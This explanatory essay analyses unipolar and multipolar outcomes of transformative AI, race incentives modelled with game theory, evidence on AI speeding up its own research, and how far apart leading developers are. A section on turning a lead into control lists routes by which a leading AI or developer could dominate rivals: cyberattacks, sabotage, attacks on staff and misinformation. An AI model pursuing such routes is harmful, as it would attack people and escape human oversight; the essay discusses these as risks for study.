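# Multipolar and unipolar scenarios for transformative AI, and what they imply for race incentives

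## What unipolar and multipolar mean, and how a race is modelled

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Several companies and states are trying to build it. A "developer" here is any company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems. The outcome is unipolar if one developer, state or AI system ends up able to overrule all the others, and multipolar if several of them keep comparable power. The distinction matters for safety long before the outcome is known, because a developer that expects the winner to take nearly everything has a strong reason to hurry, and hurrying usually means doing less to make the system safe.

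### One ruler or many

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) roughly defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It also gives a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways. The system could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Or it could be a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

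"Transformative AI" is deliberately broader than "superintelligence", which means an intellect far better than humans at nearly everything. A surveillance system could qualify as transformative if it helped its owner to control other people, even if it were useless at most other tasks. But the broader term is also less precise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to bring about change "comparable to the industrial revolution". This complicates modelling a race, because a race needs a finish line and a gradual transition may not have one.

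The vocabulary for the unipolar case comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

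The concept of a singleton covers much more than dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that stays almost invisible in daily life, and a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and enforce it themselves. A singleton can also contain many independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does. All the examples share the ability to solve global coordination problems, including arms races. If a single state goes bad, other states can intervene, take in its emigrants or overtake it. The main drawback of any singleton is that nobody is left to do this if it goes bad.

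A developer might found a singleton by force if it had a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom (2014) described in *Superintelligence* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might be insufficient today, and that domination may take much more than the power to destroy. Politically active writers tend to use other terms for this idea. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes.

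In *Superintelligence*, an outcome is unipolar only if someone both gains such an advantage and uses it around the time the first superintelligent machines appear. A multipolar outcome is a society with several competing superintelligent agencies after that transition. Because these definitions depend on timing, a world can count as multipolar at the transition and still acquire a single ruler later.

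### Three questions that get run together

Arguments about AI races often treat these as one question:

1. How many developers compete before transformative AI arrives?
2. How do they divide the gains when it does arrive?
3. How many independent powers remain in the long run?

A race with many competitors can still end with one ruler. Bostrom imagines two projects, one six months ahead of the other, that each need a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. Each takes nine months to reach a "crossover point", after which most of the system's improvement comes from its own work, and three more months to finish. When the leader finishes at month 12, its rival is six months in and still three months short of the crossover point. The leader then has a superintelligence while its rival has something not far above human level, even though both projects were well under way at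 the same time.

The leading project stays six months ahead throughout this example, but its lead in capability grows as progress speeds up. Bostrom compares the two projects to cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens once the one in front starts down the far side. The numbers are stipulated, and the conclusion depends on most of the progress falling in the last three months. Still, the example shows that the number of projects in a race does not determine how many powers emerge from it.

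History supplies a case of the reverse, in which a lone leader ended up among rivals. In 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or could have got one, for the next four years or somewhat longer. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among the intellectuals who advocated threatening or launching a first strike to keep the monopoly. The American government tried something gentler in 1946, the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the Soviet Union and its allies would lose any vote, and refused. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. A long lead produced neither conquest nor a treaty. (A superintelligent AI in the same position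 might behave less cautiously than a human government, so the precedent has limits.)

A single developer can race if it mistakenly thinks it has close rivals. For Bostrom, a race dynamic exists whenever one project fears being overtaken, even if it has no actual competitor. The Allies, for example, hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed that Germany was close to having one.

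A multipolar world could also become unipolar after the transition. Suppose two projects become superintelligent powers a few days apart. Research might now run thousands or millions of times faster than it does with human researchers, so the next big breakthrough could take hours, and a lead of a few days that was harmless before could be decisive. Bostrom adds that this effect cancels out if spying and copying speed up as much as research does. The surviving powers might also unite peacefully, by signing a treaty and setting up an agency strong enough to enforce it against any of them. That agency would in effect be a singleton.

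The treaty case most clearly separates the division of the gains from the number of powers, because it ends with one authority but may guarantee every signatory a share. In 2005, Bostrom thought that Earth-originating life would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, which is compatible with a very long period of competition first. Others think multipolar outcomes are likelier. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the book's chapter on multipolar scenarios, names the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of this view.

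How the gains are divided probably matters most to a developer deciding how fast to go. A company would have little to gain from rushing if it expected a fair treaty, even though the world would end up with one ruler. If it expected its rivals to leave it in business but nearly powerless, it would have a great deal to gain from rushing, even though the world would formally stay multipolar.

### A race between two developers

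Developers trade safety against speed because staff, money and computing time used for precautions can't also be used to make the system more capable. Researchers study these choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The first formal model of an AI race, which Bostrom summarises in *Superintelligence*, lets each team pick any level of safety, but a model with only two speeds is enough to show why developers hurry.

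Suppose developers A and B each choose once between going fast and being careful, without seeing the other's choice. The prize, meaning whatever there is to gain from transformative AI, is worth 100 in total. If they choose the same speed, they get 50 each. If only one goes fast, it gets 90 and the careful one gets 10. Each developer that goes fast adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which leaves everyone with 0.

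A developer's expected payoff is its share of the prize multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If both are careful, there is no risk and each expects 50. If only A goes fast, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 95%, so A expects 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 and B expects 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If both go fast, the chance falls to 90% and each expects 0.90 × 50 = 45.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
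| **A is careful** | A 50, B 50 | A 9.5, B 85.5 |
| **A goes fast** | A 85.5, B 9.5 | A 45, B 45 |

If B is careful, A gets 85.5 by going fast and 50 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 45 by going fast and 9.5 by being careful. Going fast is A's best response (the choice that gives a player the most, given what the other does) in both cases. B faces the same numbers, so going fast is B's best response too. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing course alone. This game has only one, in which both go fast.

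Each developer ends up with 45 when it could have had 50. Both judge the danger correctly and care about it, since the payoffs already include the risk of catastrophe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and both do worse than if they had held back.

The reason is that each choice has an externality, an effect on someone else that the chooser does not count. When A alone speeds up, B's expected payoff drops from 50 to 9.5. Of that 40.5-point drop, 40 points are expected prize that moves from B to A. The added danger accounts for only the remaining half point, because B now has just 10 points left to lose. A bears the other 4.5 points of expected damage and accepts them in return for the 40 it gains.

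In this game, the incentive to go fast comes almost entirely from the transfer of the prize. If A had to compensate B for the extra risk, A would still get 85 by going fast, well above 50. The hazard externality, which is the part of the risk from one developer's speed that falls on others, is small here mainly because the game has only two players. A real catastrophe would also harm billions of people who have no share in the prize and whose losses neither developer's calculation includes.

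The developers would still race if each fast developer added 40 percentage points of risk instead of 5. Going fast against a careful rival would give an expected payoff of 0.60 × 90 = 54, compared with 50 for being careful. Against a fast rival, going fast would give 0.20 × 50 = 10, compared with 0.60 × 10 = 6 for being careful. Both would therefore go fast, creating an 80% chance of catastrophe and leaving each with an expected payoff of 10. With a 90 to 10 split, being careful becomes the best response only when each fast developer adds more than about 44 points of risk. A more even split lowers that threshold.

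Talking alone would not fix this. Both developers prefer 50 to 45 and would happily promise to be careful, but each could then get 85.5 instead of 50 by going fast while its rival kept the promise. A rule that binds both can work if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. In the original game, going fast gains a developer 35.5 whichever speed its rival picks (85.5 minus 50, or 45 minus 9.5), so any certain penalty above 35.5 makes being careful the best response for both. In practice, it is hard to make the penalty certain. Bostrom notes that two nuclear rivals might both be better off disarmed and still fail to disarm, because each fears that the other will cheat.

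The game also treats the winner's share and the risk of catastrophe as independent numbers. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give a reason to doubt this. The United States might race to build superintelligence because it expects a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this expectation, combined with the assumption that states act rationally to survive, makes the race extremely dangerous, because it raises the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. If that is right, a bigger share for the winner brings a bigger risk of catastrophe, and a developer that counts only the bigger share will overestimate what it gains by going fast.

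## How a lead could turn into lasting control

In most industries, a company that is a few months ahead can expect its rivals to copy it and catch up. AI may be an exception, because AI systems can help to build better AI systems. Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that for this reason "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", a line that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote as typical of what people in the industry expect. Spelled out, the argument for a unipolar outcome has four premises:

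1. One developer gets ahead of the others.
2. Its AI speeds up its own research, so the gap widens.
3. The wider gap gives it power over its rivals, and not just better products.
4. It gains that power before they catch up or stop it.

All four premises have to hold for the conclusion to follow. If each had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 24%. So someone can find every premise fairly plausible and still expect several powers to survive.

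Hardly anyone disputes that some developer will be ahead, but some object that its lead may be too small to matter or may pass from company to company. Measured gaps between the leading developers are mostly a matter of months. However, outsiders see only released products, so a developer can be further ahead, or less far behind, than its public models suggest. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended between July and October 2026.

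### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose a developer's capability, measured on some index, doubles every d months, and a rival follows the same path L months later. The rival now has the capability that the leader had L months ago, and the leader has since had time for L/d doublings. The leader's capability is therefore 2^(L/d) times the rival's. For a lead of three months:

| Doubling time (d) | Doublings in three months | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
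|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 1 month | 3 | 8 times |

If both developers keep doubling at the same constant rate, this ratio never changes, even if AI's help with research is what sustains that rate. For a fixed lead in months, the ratio rises only if the growth rate increases.

For example, suppose two developers are three months apart and both double their capability every six months, so the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. The leader's newest AI then lets it double every month. Three months later, the leader's capability has grown eightfold and the follower has just reached the level where the leader began to speed up, so the leader is now eight times as capable. If the follower then speeds up in the same way, the ratio stays at 8. In this example, the gap widens during the few months when one developer has sped up and the other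 hasn't.

Whether a ratio of 8 is decisive depends on what the index measures. One widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model is expected to complete half the time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled about every 197 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. By November 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time was about 3.6 months. At those three rates, a three-month lead corresponds to ratios of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, respectively.

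The tasks behind these numbers are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic marking. METR compares the results to the work of a new hire rather than of someone who knows the project, and expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

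A model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as useful, and its owner doesn't have twice the power. An index of this kind leaves out how many copies of the model a developer can run, how much money and electricity the developer has, and whether a government or an army backs it.

### A sudden jump or a steady climb

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a lead in AI would keep widening. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might go from modest ability to far beyond human level very quickly, and that this would happen inside a single project, with progress elsewhere mattering little. One of his reasons was that fairly modest changes to an ape's brain had produced an enormous gain in power during evolution.

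Hanson accepted that growth might become extremely fast but doubted that it would be confined to one project. He thought ability comes from many separate pieces of knowledge, which no project can produce alone, and that projects buy, borrow and copy these from one another. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster without leaving one small group in charge. The main question is whether a few insights within one project could outweigh everyone else's accumulated work.

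The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a January 2026 essay that one AI can pull away only if the time it needs to double its capability through self-improvement is much shorter than its lead over the nearest competitor. Otherwise it completes only one or two rounds of improvement before the competitor starts doing the same. In Millidge's account, Yudkowsky's early theory easily met this condition because it assumed doubling times of seconds to hours. In that theory, an AI would think at about the clock speed of a computer chip, billions of steps a second. Actual models produce at most a few thousand tokens (fragments of words) a second, and training a successor takes perhaps three to six months.

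By this standard, current progress looks too slow. The doubling time on METR's tasks is 3.6 months, which is longer than a three-month lead, when it would need to be much shorter. But developers can also improve an AI system by rewriting the software around the model, which takes much less time than training a new one. A future system might also learn new skills while it works, as people do. Millidge leans against a runaway loop, but only weakly.

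A gradual takeoff could also produce a winner. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made this case in 2019. Suppose that reliably defeating a rival takes a technological edge equal to ten years of progress at the present pace. If research everywhere runs ten times faster, a one-year lead supplies that edge. At forty times, three months is enough. The leader doesn't need a sudden leap, because each month of lead represents more progress. The weak point is that better designs still have to be turned into equipment. If factories and armies speed up less than research does, a three-month research lead might still amount to only a little more than a three-month lead in deployed equipment.

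Millidge considers another gradual route, in which several AI systems grow quickly and the one with a head start eventually eclipses the rest. This requires that having more resources raises an actor's percentage growth rate. If twice the capital yields only twice the new capital, a leader and its rival grow at the same percentage rate, so the ratio between them stays constant even as the absolute gap widens. Large human organisations often get less than proportional returns because their members work at cross purposes. Millidge suspects that AI systems would have less of this problem, since copies could share goals and communicate far faster than people.

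### Is AI research speeding itself up?

The best evidence on the feedback loop is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

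METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, didn't explain the acceleration. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers rather than working alone.

If a doubled pace lasts and the lead in months stays the same, the ratio between leader and follower is squared, so 1.4 becomes about 2. But METR studied only one company, Anthropic. It is also gaining months on its rivals if they have sped up less, and losing months if they have sped up more.

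The true acceleration may be smaller than the headline number, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because making individuals faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

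Readers also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Hanson's objection relies on ideas spreading between projects, but a leader that can keep its methods secret while reading what everyone else publishes should lose its lead more slowly.

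An acceleration can have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures but showed no acceleration on a fourth. These models arrived alongside changes in training and the use of much more computing power per answer. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI played a large role at Anthropic in late 2025.

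Rapid progress does not establish that AI self-improvement can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, by analogy with epidemics, that compares how strongly each improvement feeds into the next with how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements compound from one generation of models to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

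*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to locate the threshold with real data. It calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when staff numbers and chip supply stay fixed. In its model, this happens when a 1% improvement in algorithms (which lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power) raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. Past discoveries usually make the next ones harder to find, so better AI has to speed up research enough to offset this.

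In their rough calculation, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so tripling effort roughly triples efficiency. Tripling efficiency adds around 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. To keep the loop going without more staff or chips, those 7 points must themselves triple research effort, which means about 15% more effort per point.

The observed figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. Even if AI had made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive over that range, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate, the gain would be only 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues published this in September 2026, before METR's assessment, and they expect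 the return per point to be rising. The comparison also relies on staff surveys and a single index, so I would read it only as rough evidence that the threshold isn't absurdly far away.

Even below the threshold, the ratio between a leader and its followers widens whenever growth accelerates, including when the acceleration depends on buying more chips every year. The threshold determines whether the ratio could keep widening without additional chips.

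Chips may be the main obstacle, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If extra thinking can substitute for missing compute, a million AI researchers could keep making progress by designing cleverer experiments, but otherwise they would mostly be waiting for compute to run their tests. Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024 as the relative price of the two changed. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can readily replace the other and 0 when it can't replace it at all.

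Their first model gave 2.58, which means that thinking substitutes easily for compute. Their second model accounted for experiments near the frontier needing more compute as the largest models grow, and it gave a result indistinguishable from 0. In that case, growth could be explosive only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, and human researchers could then have set it off without AI. The data are too limited to determine which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute.

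More than a year later, the review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still called the evidence on compute mixed, for much the same reason. It is unclear whether experiments have to get larger as the largest training runs do in order to stay useful. METR saw no significant bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view changed several times during the assessment. If compute does turn out to limit progress, the advantage shifts from developers with better ideas toward those with more chips.

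AI working alone was still a weak researcher in one test from July 2026. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task that volunteers had already optimised heavily, with a budget of up to $10,000 a run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, whereas human contributors needed about $2,500 of work for each 1%. Developers have since built stronger models, which could do better.

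### From better AI to power over rivals

If the gap does widen, the developer will have an AI that is much better at improving AI, but it may not be much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help with algorithms and other easily checked work, from "broad" ones that matter in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind, so a developer's AI could become far better at mathematics and coding while remaining ordinary at running a factory or persuading a parliament. A narrow lead is still a concern, since narrow progress might produce a method that makes AI learn everything faster, and skill with software is already a form of power when rivals depend on computers.

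Millidge discusses several ways a leader could turn capability into control. It might sabotage its rivals' computer systems, attack the people who work on those systems, or spread false information to misdirect its rivals' research. It might also win political influence and use it to restrict competing projects, or earn enough money to outbid everyone for staff and chips. These routes differ greatly in speed. Elections are years apart, and cornering the chip market would probably take longer than a lead of a few months. Millidge therefore regards cyberattack as the most obvious fast route.

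Whether such an attack would work depends on the balance between offence and defence at the time. If the race was close, the defenders would have AI only slightly weaker than the attacker's. Millidge thinks cybersecurity generally favours the defender, but also suspects a fully developed superintelligence would be very good at breaking into computer systems.

The leader also has to secure lasting control before its rivals catch up. It has from when its own rapid improvement pays off until its rivals reach the same point, so a closer race leaves it less time. Physical and political limits use up some of that time. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 American data-centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. A government that felt threatened could do far more than refuse planning permission.

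Rivals can also join forces against a leader. Suppose four developers hold 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of the world's usable AI capability. The leader outmatches each of the others, but any two of them combined outmatch the leader. Millidge compares this to multiplayer strategy games, where players combine against one whose lead keeps growing. He expects a fairly stable group of several AI powers unless growth is extremely fast. However, the rivals have to notice the threat early and trust each other enough to act, and it is far from certain that several systems would stay in balance for long.

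Millidge concludes that if a single ruler would probably be bad, even a developer with no hope of winning has a reason to hurry, because staying close behind shortens the time the leader has to turn its lead into control. A laggard that hurries for this reason increases the risk of an accident in order to reduce the risk of domination. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the leader would otherwise be to take control. Good defences also have a mixed effect, since whatever stops a dangerous AI from taking over also stops a safe one from disabling its dangerous competitors.

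## Why several developers are expected to stay close together

A leading developer with rivals close behind has little time to turn its lead into control, and recent leaders have all had such rivals. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI finds that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

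Developers stay close together because ideas leak, some companies give their models away, investors and customers deal with more than one developer, and governments want AI that a rival can't switch off. These are good reasons to expect several developers to reach transformative AI at about the same time, but weaker reasons to expect several powers to remain after it arrives.

### How far apart the developers are

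On the Arena leaderboard, people choose between two models' answers, and their votes are used to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, gives the ratings for March 2026. Anthropic led with 1,503, followed by xAI (1,495), Google (1,494), OpenAI (1,481) and Alibaba (1,449). By the standard Elo formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to xAI's about 51% of the time, and to Alibaba's about 58% of the time.

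The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several hard benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that six developers had a model scoring above 50 in mid-July 2026, up from two in early June. Anthropic's best model scored 60, OpenAI's 59, the Chinese start-up Moonshot's 57, SpaceXAI's 54 and Meta's 51.

Other comparisons set American models against Chinese ones, or closed models against open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The two comparisons overlap because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day and finds the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), makes a similar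 comparison of hacking skills, using 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence, which gives the Chinese shortfall as a percentage.

| Gap | Measured by | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese models | Bloomberg Intelligence | 10–15% (average over previous 12 months) | 6% (June 2026) | Shrank |
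| Closed and open-weight, general ability | Epoch AI | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Grew slightly |
| Closed and open-weight, general ability | Stanford HAI | 0.5% (August 2024) | 3.3% (March 2026) | Grew |
| Closed and open-weight, hacking | UK AISI | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (mid-2026) | Shrank |

So there is no single trend. *How far behind are open models?*, which pools 17 benchmarks, finds that the open-weight gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Stanford HAI found that R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and that Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. The gap between Chinese and American models then narrowed over the summer as Zhipu and Moonshot released strong models, and seems to have widened again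 in the autumn. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in late November. Artificial Analysis changed its method between July and November, so this 18-point gap isn't comparable with the three-point gap in July.

The gap between American and Chinese models has been steadier when measured in months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, and every model at the frontier has been American. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months in December 2026.

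Percentages are a poor guide to how close developers are, because they depend on where a scale starts. Adding 1,000 points to every Arena rating would leave every predicted vote unchanged but would cut the gap between first and fifth from 3.6% to 2.2%. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave the gap as around 3%, the lowest on record, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 28% below the leader in the November scores.

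The lag in months also depends on how it is defined. Epoch AI's estimate of four months requires only that the open-weight model's score be statistically indistinguishable from the older closed model's. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The raw gap was 8 index points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the frontier.

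### Why public tests can hide a lead

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government testing body, evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, the model looked about as good as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's own set, which included unpublished tests, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026). CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't select the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

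Easy tests make models look closer in ability than they are. DeepSeek V4 came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, where both scored at least 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. GPT-5.5 leads by 460 points on CAISI's combined scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

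Developers can also train their models for the tests they expect others to look at. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that open-weight models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

A model can also be close to the frontier overall but well behind in a particular skill. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Dario Amodei estimated in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But the British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated its hacking skills significantly below those of the newest frontier models. Cyberattacks are probably the fastest way to turn a lead into control,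 so this gap may matter more than the general one.

On the other hand, UK AISI may slightly overstate the lag of open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from the ones it tested. But none of these tests covers models that companies haven't released, and the leading closed developers have commercial and safety reasons to withhold their best models.

The word "behind" is also ambiguous. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to get where the leader is now. Nearly all published figures measure the backward-looking gap. The two gaps are equal only while everyone moves at the same steady speed.

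Suppose a leader is 6 points ahead and both developers gain 1 point a month. The follower is where the leader was six months ago, and it needs six months to reach the leader's current position. The leader then speeds up to 2 points a month. Six months later it has gained 12 points and the follower 6, so the lead has grown to 12 points. The backward-looking gap is still six months, because the follower has only just reached the position the leader held when it sped up. But at its present speed, the follower needs 12 months to reach the leader's new position. If AI is speeding up research at one company more than at others, the usual measurements will be slow to show it.

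### Ideas leak, but copying takes time

Knowing that a method works makes it much easier to copy. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 while disclosing little about how it worked. Researchers had long suspected that letting a model reason at length before answering would help. The release confirmed that it did at scale, and DeepSeek had R1 ready four months later. Sometimes the leader publishes its method, as Google did in 2017 with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI then used it to overtake Google.

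Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. But it argues that such copying is unlikely to make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Large companies also learn from small ones, by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. And a follower that fully understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it.

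Copying therefore probably stops a lead from growing to many years, but it can't bring a follower closer than the time it takes to repeat the work. A persistent lag of several months is roughly what one would expect.

Staff who change employers also spread ideas, though mostly not from the United States to China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research showing that, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Some prominent people have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, but Chinese companies offer roughly an eighth of what American companies pay and much less computing power for experiments.

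Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, helps followers much more than leaders, since the leader has no better model to learn from. Epoch AI reports that a small model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on R1's outputs, scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 79.8% for R1 itself. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for much, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Distilled models also tend to do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use.

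The practice seems to have grown. Arbel and Tokson mention more than 16 million exchanges that Anthropic traced to three Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September 2026, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation and credits changes to the model's design.

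Leaders can partly prevent distillation. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but delayed it, and one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were among the reasons. A leader could go further and sell its best model only to selected customers, or not sell it at all, but it would lose income it needs to develop the next one.

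### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. If the best open-weight model is six months behind the frontier, every government and company with enough chips to run it is at most about six months behind in the AI it can use. After the success of DeepSeek's open-weight model R1, several other Chinese companies began publishing their weights too. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

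Companies have to keep funding these open releases, however. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Giving models away makes it hard for them to earn more. In April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving toward closed releases. Meta, which had argued publicly for openness in 2024, was reportedly preparing a closed model, with open versions to follow "eventually". If the strongest followers stopped releasing their models openly, the gap between open and closed models would widen even if the companies themselves had fallen no further behind.

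Downloading a model also doesn't give anyone the staff, data and computing power to build its successor. Open weights spread capability widely but add fewer serious competitors than the number of downloads suggests.

### Money, chips and customers

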